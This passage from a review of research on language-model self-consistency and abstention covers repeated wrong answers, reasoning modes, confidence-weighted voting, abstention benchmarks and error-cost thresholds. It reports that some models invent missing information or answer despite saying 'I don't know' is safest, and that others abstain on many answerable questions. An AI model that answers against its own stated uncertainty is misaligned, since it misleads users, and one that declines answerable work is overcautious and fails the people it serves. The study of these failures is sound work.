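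The apparent difference between model families could instead come from how the batches were collected. The gpt-4.1 batches came from many people using their own prompts, at temperatures the data files don't record. All the open-model batches used one prompt and one temperature. If different prompts make a model favor different wrong answers, one person's batch will predict another's poorly, and some agreement will be left unexplained whatever the model. When the researchers let the preferences vary from batch to batch, the simulation produced more than enough agreement to account for the AIME results. Sampling gpt-4.1 with one fixed prompt would show whether the difference is real.

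The results for the open models are easier to interpret. With a fixed prompt, their samples behaved like independent draws from a distribution in which a wrong answer was often the most likely. More samples would estimate that distribution more precisely but wouldn't reveal that the most likely answer is wrong. The decomposition also can't explain why that answer is the most likely.

### Switching reasoning on and off in the same model

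Models that write out long reasoning before answering usually make fewer errors, so they might also make fewer self-consistent errors. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't settle this, because the two usually differ in training data and size too. Althoubi (2026) avoided this problem in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* by testing Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each of which can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

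Althoubi drew eight samples per problem and measured how often wrong answers matched. For a problem with n wrong samples, of which nₐ give wrong answer a, the collision index is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. This is the probability that two wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. Suppose two of the eight samples are right and the six wrong ones split 4, 1 and 1. The index is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 0)/(6 × 5) = 12/30, or 0.4. If all six wrong samples matched, it would be 1.

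The table gives the average index over problems with at least two wrong samples. The last two columns show the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right.

| Question set | Model | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
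| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.163 | 0.594 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

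(MATH-500 and AMC, like AIME, contain math problems without answer options.)

Reasoning raised the collision index in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.133. Part of this increase could come from a change in which problems are counted, because the model gets only the harder ones wrong when it reasons. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.124. Several of the differences could be due to chance, and the ten comparisons involve only two models.

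The last two columns show the benefit of reasoning. With reasoning on, the share of problems that the model got mostly wrong fell in every comparison, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. These are the problems where the spread of wrong answers can affect a vote, because the right answer nearly always wins when most samples are right. They also include problems with no right samples, which no vote can fix. However, the wrong answers that remained with reasoning on were more alike.

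The two effects roughly cancel out when voting is used to improve accuracy. On MATH-500, voting among eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors on average, both for the four reasoning models and for the four without reasoning. Reasoning made agreement slightly less useful for deciding when to abstain. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four sets combined. The larger model showed a similar drop. Agreement still ranked answers fairly well, and a user would see far fewer errors with reasoning on.

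In Ding's data, by contrast, reasoning made high agreement more trustworthy. When gpt-4.1-mini wrote out its reasoning on GPQA, the share of questions with at least 80% agreement stayed at 59%, but the majority answer was wrong in 28% of those cases, down from 39%. The collision index uses only wrong samples, so it doesn't measure this kind of improvement.

Althoubi offers the concentration of errors as a reason for the failure that Bahuguna left unexplained. It can be only part of the reason, because Bahuguna's models had no special reasoning mode. Qwen3's wrong answers on GPQA also matched 61–65% of the time with reasoning off, well above the 33% expected from random choice among three wrong options.

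### Weighting votes by confidence

If wrong answers tend to match, giving more weight to confident samples might help the right answer win. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes with eight models and five question sets, 280 combinations in all. The weights came from signals such as token probabilities, response length and the model's own judgment of its answer, and one method combined six signals.

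None of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote after a correction for the number of tests. Before the correction, five looked significant, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

The experiment tested which answer to give, and every method always gave one. A confidence signal that doesn't help choose between sampled answers to the same question might still help decide which questions to skip, as Bahuguna's comparison between questions suggests. But an operator would need to check the signal on the model in use. In the fitted combination for Qwen3-8B, a high probability for an answer counted for it with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on.

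### Reasoning training and abstention

A model can also abstain without comparing samples, by replying that it can't answer. Reasoning training seems to make this less likely. *AbstentionBench* reports an average drop of 24% in abstention when comparing reasoning-trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-32B with the originals. The reasoning versions often invented the missing information, and sometimes expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer improved their accuracy on answerable questions but generally made them worse at abstaining.

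Models sometimes detect a problem with a question but continue anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models had some internal recognition that a problem was unsolvable but didn't act on it. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the reasoning text. On questions that called for abstention, models identified the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning and then carried on.

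Later models haven't clearly fixed this. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared ordinary and reasoning versions of six models, including Qwen3-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining relative to how well they answered, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models would question impossible or ambiguous instructions for a robot. Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort lowered its abstention rate.

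*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight more recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. When the researchers replaced the correct option with a wrong one, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for only ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each. These results show that a model can abstain often without being much more likely to abstain when the correct option is missing. The test didn't vary reasoning, so it can't show whether reasoning was the cause.

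The effect of reasoning training isn't inevitable. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained several small reasoning models with a reward that penalized them for continuing to reason after they had established whether crucial information was missing. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models kept their ability to answer. The training questions came from the same collections as the test questions, so the gain may be smaller on questions from other collections.

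All these tests use questions that have no definite answer or, in the Arctic test, no correct option. A model that learned to detect missing information could still assign high confidence to a false fact.

### Changing the question instead of the sample

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested whether repeated errors persist when the question changes. They gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, most from professional exams, and changed each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing or translating it, reordering the options, and adding true or irrelevant text. For each kind of change, they compared the original answer with the answers to three changed versions and scored their consistency from 0 to 1.

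Here is how their 23,170 results divide at a threshold of 0.8:

| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Answers that scored below 0.8 were wrong nearly six times as often as the rest. But because most answers scored at least 0.8, 60% of all errors did too. If the system abstained below 0.8, its error rate would fall from 8.7% to 5.8%, and it would still answer 90% of the questions. In 77.7% of the high-consistency errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

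The researchers also found that raising the threshold above 0.8 removed few additional errors. This is partly because, with four answers to a multiple-choice question, no score is possible between 0.59 (a 3–1 split) and 1 (full agreement).

The two models shared many of these errors. Of the 4,264 results available for both, 159 were high-consistency errors for each model, compared with about 45 expected if the models erred independently. If each model had its usual error pattern in this group, roughly 70% of one model's high-consistency errors were shared by the other. That is far above Tan and colleagues' 9.6%, although a single repeatedly missed question can count several times here, once for each kind of change. A second strong model may therefore catch fewer repeated errors than the older result suggests.

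### From repeated samples to reviews and challenges

Most of these findings come from asking the same question repeatedly. That is true of the growing share of self-consistent errors, Bahuguna's audit, the decomposition, the collision index, and all of Ding's results except the test with reordered options. None of the studies ran COOPERATE-self or COMPETE on self-consistent errors, so we can only infer how those methods would perform.

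The inference is fairly strong for expert review, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer will probably write background passages that support it, and its reviewers will read those passages. Tan and colleagues' self-judgment scores show that direct review detects such errors less well than other errors, but better than chance on average. Their test used one direct question, so separate reviewers might do better or worse.

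In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, produce output to a specification and then judge whether it met that specification. In one test, a model wrote a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and later had to say whether the reasoning was complete. Models that agreed with their own earlier work more often also repeated more physician-confirmed clinical mistakes, even after accounting for their scores on medical exam questions. The link held between models but not between topics within a model, and ten models is a small sample. The results still give operators reason not to assume that a model whose judgments match its own output is a safer choice for the judge step.

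For COMPETE, the inference is weaker. Fifteen matching samples show that the model strongly prefers an answer when the prompt contains no argument against it, but not how the model will respond when a passage supplies one. In the 2023 debates, ChatGPT often gave up right answers that it had repeated in every sample, so a model might also give up a self-consistent error when challenged. This would help only if models gave up such errors more often than equally consistent right answers, which those debates didn't test.

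A simple, direct test would be to collect answers that a model repeats in all 15 samples, separate the right ones from the wrong ones, and run both checks on each group. If a check withheld the same share of answers from both groups, it could not detect self-consistent errors, however often it made the model change its answer.

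## When disagreement should lead to abstention

If a model repeats a wrong answer under every check, there is no disagreement to act on. When a check does produce disagreement, whether to withhold the answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, how often the model is right, and how much more often the check disagrees with wrong answers than with right ones.

### How confident the system needs to be

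Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and abstaining scores 0. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected score for giving it is

p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) show in *Honesty over Accuracy* that this is above 0 only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). So p must be above 0.5 if L = 1, 0.8 if L = 4 and 0.99 if L = 100. Kalai and colleagues proposed the same rule in reverse, starting from the required confidence t and setting the penalty at t/(1 − t).

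Abstaining may also carry a penalty, for instance if a person then has to answer the question. If the penalty is a points, the threshold falls to (L − a)/(1 + L). With L = 4 and a = 0.5, the system should answer whenever p is above 0.7.

### How much an objection changes the probability

If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a check disagrees with 30% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, then the check agrees with 420 right answers and 120 wrong ones. An answer it agrees with therefore has a 0.778 chance of being right (420/540). The check disagrees with 180 right answers and 280 wrong ones, so an answer it disagrees with has a 0.391 chance of being right (180/460).

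If the model gets 900 questions right, 270 right answers and 70 wrong ones fail the same check, so an answer that fails still has a 270/340 (0.794) chance of being right.

 Most of its objections are false alarms because there are so few wrong answers left to find.

| Accuracy before the check | Check | Probability correct | Decision if L = 1 | Decision if L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Agrees | 0.778 | Answer | Abstain |
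| 60% | Dissents | 0.391 | Abstain | Abstain |
| 90% | Agrees | 0.955 | Answer | Answer |
| 90% | Dissents | 0.794 | Answer | Abstain |

The check affects the decision only when the threshold lies between the two probabilities. At 60% accuracy and L = 4, the system should abstain whatever the result of the check, and at 90% accuracy and L = 1, it should always answer. Even when the check affects the decision, the gain may be small. The check raises the average score per question from 0.20 to 0.30 at 60% accuracy and L = 1, but only from 0.50 to 0.51 at 90% accuracy and L = 4.

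A check that disagrees with right and wrong answers equally often gives no evidence about whether an answer is right. If it disagrees with 90% of each, it catches 90% of the errors, but an answer with a 60% chance of being right still has a 60% chance whether the check agrees or disagrees.

Second Guess adds an "I don't know" option and checks whether the answer changes. According to its published counts, 84% of unchanged answers on CommonsenseQA were right, compared with 43% of changed ones, so under the rule, the models should give only the unchanged answers at both L = 1 and L = 4. On SuperGPQA, only 47% of unchanged answers were right, so the best policy for those small models would have been to answer nothing, even at L = 1.

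*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) shows the opposite situation, in which the models were usually right to begin with. It tested a self-questioning method with 11 models on TruthfulQA. One version withheld answers to an average of 100.5 questions per model and cut the error rate by 4.22 percentage points, or about a third. But ordinary step-by-step prompting had answered 68.7% of those questions correctly, so withholding the answers is worthwhile only if L is above about 2.2.

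Two objections are stronger evidence of an error than one if the checks err independently. In the 90% example, a second independent objection would lower the probability that the answer is correct from 0.794 to 0.623. If the second check repeats the first, the probability stays at 0.794. Reviewers prompted from one model often come close to repeating each other.

### Finding out why the answers differ

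The rule assumes that the question has one right answer and that the only choices are to answer or abstain. Some disagreements call for a different response.

| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Samples give different birthdays for a little-known person | Abstain, or look up the fact |
| Ambiguous question | "Who was prime minister of Canada in 1920?" | Ask what the user means, or answer each reading |
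| False premise | "Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" | Correct the premise |
| Matter of opinion | "Was Mozart a greater composer than Beethoven?" | Present several views |

A majority vote among samples can be misleading when a question has a false premise or asks for an opinion. Suppose the question is why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, when the prize cited his work on the photoelectric effect. If eight samples explain why relativity won and two point out the mistake, the majority answer is wrong, so an objection to the premise is worth checking however few samples contain it. On a matter of opinion, ten matching samples show only that the model is biased toward one side.

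The Canadian example comes from Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* The answer was Robert Borden in some samples and Arthur Meighen in others, but both groups included the fact that the prime minister changed in July. The model had the facts, and the samples differed because both men held the office in 1920.

Nan and colleagues tested whether a model can make this diagnosis automatically. They sampled ten answers per question and kept the questions whose answers had high entropy. A second model, o1-mini, then read the answers and labeled the cause of the disagreement as ambiguity, missing knowledge or both. The prompt attributed the answers to a fictional person called Tom.

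To test the labels, the researchers clarified each question and sampled again. If ambiguity had caused the disagreement, clarification should reduce it most. These are the reductions in entropy on AmbigQA:

| Label | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 37.1% | 42.1% |
| Both | 28.1% | 32.3% |
| Missing knowledge | 24.3% | 30.2% |

The order was as expected, but the differences were modest. Clarification also helped considerably when the label was "missing knowledge", perhaps because a clearer question contains more information. The order was the same when Llama 3 8B diagnosed its own answers. The experiment had no known correct labels, so it can't show how often an individual diagnosis was right.

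The causes of disagreement can overlap. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) separates ambiguous input, missing knowledge and sampling randomness, but notes that an ambiguous prompt can also increase the variation from sampling. A system that has to choose one response could reasonably ask for clarification first, since the user's reply may resolve the disagreement and asking does less harm than a wrong answer.

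### Using the reasons as well as the votes

Two 3–2 votes can deserve different levels of trust, even on questions with one right answer. The minority may have found a fact that the majority missed, or it may have followed the same reasoning but made a mistake at the last step.

In *DiscoUQ*, Jiang (2026) used disagreement among five copies of Qwen3.5-27B to estimate the probability that the majority answer was right. Their prompts gave the copies different roles, including a devil's advocate and a systematic verifier. Whenever the copies disagreed, another call to the model scored features of the disagreement, such as how much evidence the two sides shared, how strong the minority's argument was and how late the reasoning diverged. A simple statistical model, fitted to questions with known answers, turned these scores and the vote into the probability.

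Across four question sets, this probability had an average AUROC of 0.802, compared with 0.770 for the vote count. It was also better calibrated, with an average gap of 0.036 between the estimated probability and the actual share of correct answers, compared with 0.084 for the vote count. Calibration matters because the decision rule compares the probability itself with L/(1 + L), so ranking answers well isn't enough.

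In close votes on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Jiang found that the majority was right on 60.3% of questions where the sides shared much of their evidence and diverged late, compared with 25.0% where they shared little. This fits the idea behind the method, but the second group had only eight questions. Even 60.3% accuracy would justify answering only if L were below about 1.5.

A simpler design used a single call that read all five responses and gave its own answer and confidence. Its average AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.791, but it did better on the closest votes. On MMLU, it could answer 91.2% of questions at 95% accuracy, compared with 65.6% for Jiang's method and 40.4% for the vote. Part of this advantage arises because the call could replace the majority's answer with a better one, which may be more useful to an operator than a better estimate of whether the majority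 is right.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

CIC, the thresholding method from *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, guards against a lucky test result by calculating an upper limit for the true error rate. If a threshold lets through n answers, of which f are wrong, one version of the limit is

f/n + √(ln(K/δ)/(2n)),

where K is the number of thresholds under consideration and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.

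Suppose the operator wants at most 10% of given answers to be wrong, considers 20 thresholds and sets δ at 0.05. A threshold that lets through 500 answers with 20 errors has an observed error rate of 4%, but its upper limit is 11.7%, so it fails. With 1,000 answers and 40 errors, the limit is 9.5% and the threshold passes. CIC can also use the Clopper–Pearson limit, an exact calculation for error counts. That limit would be about 7% for the smaller sample, so the threshold would pass, and the choice of formula can therefore determine whether a system may answer at all.

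The guarantee holds for any uncertainty score, but it can't make a poor score useful. If a score is unrelated to correctness and the model is wrong 40% of the time, about 40% of the answers it gives will be wrong at every threshold. CIC will then almost always report that a 10% error target is unattainable.

The proof assumes that the test questions and later questions are exchangeable, which in practice means that they come from the same mix. It also assumes that the model and its sampling settings stay fixed, and that the operator chooses the list of thresholds before seeing the results. The published pseudocode breaks the last assumption by trying every observed score as a threshold, and it also leaves out the correction for K. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the procedure as published.

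The guarantee also applies to the overall error rate across the answers the system gives. A system could meet a 10% target while getting 30% of its tax law answers wrong, if few users ask about tax law.

### When the questions change

A threshold can fail even if the check works as well as before. In the earlier example, the model is 90% accurate, and 4.5% of the answers that pass the check are wrong. If users start asking harder questions and accuracy falls to 60%, that figure rises to 22%, even though the check still objects to 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones.

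*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested certified thresholds on a small Qwen3 model in nine changed environments, with three runs in each. One rule set its threshold using both original and changed questions. The other used the original questions and applied a separate threshold to unfamiliar inputs. The first rule exceeded the 10% error limit in 8 of the 27 tests and the second in 4, even though their average error rates were 7.5% and 5.2%, both below the limit.

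With a 5% limit, the second rule had no violations only because it could not certify any threshold and so answered nothing. It had 12 violations with a 20% limit.

Thresholds sometimes transfer better. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) chose thresholds using LongFact, a set of prompts for long factual answers, and tested them on another set, FactScore. They did less well there, but error rates stayed broadly in line with the targets. The two sets test similar abilities, which may explain why the thresholds transferred better. An operator can't assume that a new group of users will resemble the old one as closely, so they need to check a sample of recent questions from time to time.

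### Comparing methods at the same coverage

A method can also achieve a low error rate by answering few questions, as COMPETE did in 2024. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares methods at equal coverage and separates the errors avoided by answering better from those avoided by choosing better which answers to withhold.

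Let r₀ be the error rate without abstention and c the coverage. The error rate among the answers given is

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) G_dis.

G_ans is the number of wrong answers the method corrects minus the number of correct answers it makes wrong, divided by the number of answers given. G_dis is the share of questions the method declines to answer that the original model got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and a check withholds 400 answers, 80% of them wrong. That removes 320 errors and leaves 80 among the 600 answers the model still gives, an error rate of 13.3%. If training also produces a net gain of 30 correct answers among those 600, 50 errors remain and the rate falls to 8.3%, even though the check is no better at choosing which answers to withhold.

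Zhang and colleagues used this formula to compare semantic entropy with TruthRL, a method that trains a model to abstain. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.6% of the answers withheld by semantic entropy were wrong, against 84.3% for TruthRL. TruthRL still had a lower error rate because the training also improved the models' answers. When a basic score from token probabilities was used to withhold answers, only 59.5% of those withheld were wrong. Comparing TruthRL with that score alone would have made the trained models look much better at recognizing their own errors.

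The researchers then trained the models only for accuracy and used a separate score to decide which answers to withhold. When the score came from a probe on the model's activations, this method had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. The advantage is small, but a separate score also lets the operator change the threshold without retraining.

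Changing the reward for abstention in TruthRL had little effect on how often the model answered. The researchers trained versions that gave abstention a reward of −0.5, 0 or 0.5, with 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. An ideal model would answer when its probability of being correct was above 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, respectively. In eight of nine settings, coverage (the share of questions answered) varied by less than five percentage points across the three versions.

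### Telling the model what an error costs

An operator could try stating the penalty in the prompt instead of doing the calculation. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers allowed the models to answer "I don't know", set the penalty for an error at 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and instructed the models to maximize their expected score.

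On 1,273 medical exam questions from MedQA, no model abstained, although the models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 100 per wrong answer, even a 6% error rate gives an average score of about −5 per question, whereas abstaining on everything would score 0. On the harder GPQA, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% without a penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100. This increase is far too small, since a penalty that high requires 99% confidence to justify answering.

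In one case, DeepSeek-V3 flagged an arithmetic problem about two salaries as ambiguous and wrote that, given the 5-point penalty, the safest reply was "I don't know". It still gave a number, which was incorrect.

Training with the penalty had a larger effect. Mohamadi and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B on competition math with different values of the penalty L. Raising L from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.8% of problems, but it also reduced correct answers from 88.5% to 62.9%, as abstentions rose from almost none to 34.4%. A single model trained on prompts with varying penalties changed its abstention rate by only 8 percentage points.

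They also tested the decision rule directly on a model trained to state its confidence. At L = 10, the rule requires a confidence of 0.91. With that threshold, the model answered 42.7% of problems correctly and 2.6% incorrectly, for an average score of about 0.17. The model trained at L = 10 scored about 0.35. The rule is correct when the probabilities are accurate, but at high thresholds, small errors in the stated confidence can make the model withhold many correct answers.

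### How often models abstain by default

Newer models differ widely in how often they choose an "I abstain" option when the prompt mentions no penalty. The table gives each model's rates on the 194 questions in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows the approximate share of the answers each model gave that were right when the correct option was present.

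| Model | Abstained, correct option present | Abstained, correct option removed | Given answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 60% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
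| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |

If half the questions lack a correct option, an abstention from ChatGPT Astra raises the probability that it's missing from 50% to only 54%.

The study counts every abstention as false when the correct option is present, but many may have been sensible. ChatGPT Astra answered only 37% of those questions and got about 92% of its answers right. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra answered all of them and got about 52% right. If each wrong answer loses one point (L = 1), Astra would average about 0.31 points per question and Terra about 0.04. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on nearly half the questions but was no more accurate than the Gemini models on the rest, so a high abstention rate doesn't guarantee that a model is abstaining on the right questions.

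Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic expert reviewed them, so some of the answer keys may be wrong. Still, the spread is large enough that replacing one model with another can change how many questions a system answers before any separate check runs.

### Looking up the fact and checking again

If missing knowledge caused the disagreement, the system can search for the fact instead of stopping. Feng and colleagues proposed this order in 2024:

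1. The model answers without any documents, and a check decides whether to accept the answer.
2. If the check rejects it, the system retrieves a document and the model answers again.
3. The check runs on the new answer. If it rejects that too, the system abstains.

The second check is needed because a search can return an irrelevant or misleading document. With COMPETE as the check and Mistral-7B as the model, the procedure cut the error rate by a relative 21.2% to 56.6% on MMLU and Knowledge Crosswords, partly because the model answered fewer questions.

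The check must still work when a retrieved document is added to the prompt. On MMLU, retrieval lowered COMPETE's reliable accuracy only from 0.735 to 0.720, but it lowered the stated-confidence method's from 0.648 to 0.515. A threshold set without documents may therefore be unsuitable for prompts that contain them.

Nan and colleagues used disagreement to decide what to search for. In one example, ten answers about a flashlight split evenly between two sequences of energy changes. The diagnosis was that some answers mistook the battery's stored chemical energy for electrical energy. The system then searched for an explanation of the missing idea and added it to the prompt. On physics questions with high disagreement, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 29.6% to 72.2%, while Llama 3 8B's rose only from 28.3% to 34.8%.

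The main experiment didn't compare retrieval guided by the diagnosis with searching for the original question, so it's unclear how much the diagnosis contributed. Some samples were also small. For o1-mini on chemistry, the reported rise from 52.2% to 56.5% would match one extra correct answer out of 23 questions. Of the 40 physics and chemistry questions the researchers inspected, the model still got 23 wrong after retrieval, mostly because of faulty logic or calculation, which looking up a fact doesn't fix.

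After retrieval, the decision rule applies again, starting from the new accuracy of 72.2%. The system should now answer if L = 1 and abstain if L = 4. If the check from the earlier example then agreed with the new answer, the probability that the answer is correct would rise to 85.8%, which is high enough to answer at L = 4 as well.

A system can also ask again when the model abstains. Mohamadi and colleagues did this with a small model they had trained at L = 1 on logic puzzles, stopping at the first reply other than "I don't know". With up to 64 attempts, correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and errors rose from about 3% to 7%. The extra attempts added 15 points of correct answers and 4 points of errors, so retrying is better than accepting the original abstentions only if L is below about 3.75.

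### Checking each step

When a question takes several steps, a model may fail at only one of them, and checking each step can show where to look for help. Each step needs a stricter threshold than the final answer. If three steps are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 72.9% of the time. For all three to be right with probability 0.8, which L = 4 requires, each step must be right with probability of about 0.93.

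For the three-step questions from Knowledge Crosswords, Feng and colleagues also compared the number of steps on which COMPETE abstained with the number that the model got wrong.

| | One step wrong | Two steps wrong | Three steps wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained on one | 351 | 153 | 12 |
| Abstained on two | 91 | 512 | 63 |
| Abstained on three | 30 | 20 | 156 |

The number of steps the system abstained on matched the number of wrong steps in 1,019 of 1,388 cases (73.4%). Always guessing two would have matched in 49.4%, so the check did provide information about how many steps had failed. But a match doesn't show that the system found the right steps, because abstaining on the first step when only the third was wrong would also count as a match. The system abstained on too few steps in 228 cases, leaving at least one wrong step in the chain, and on too many in 141.
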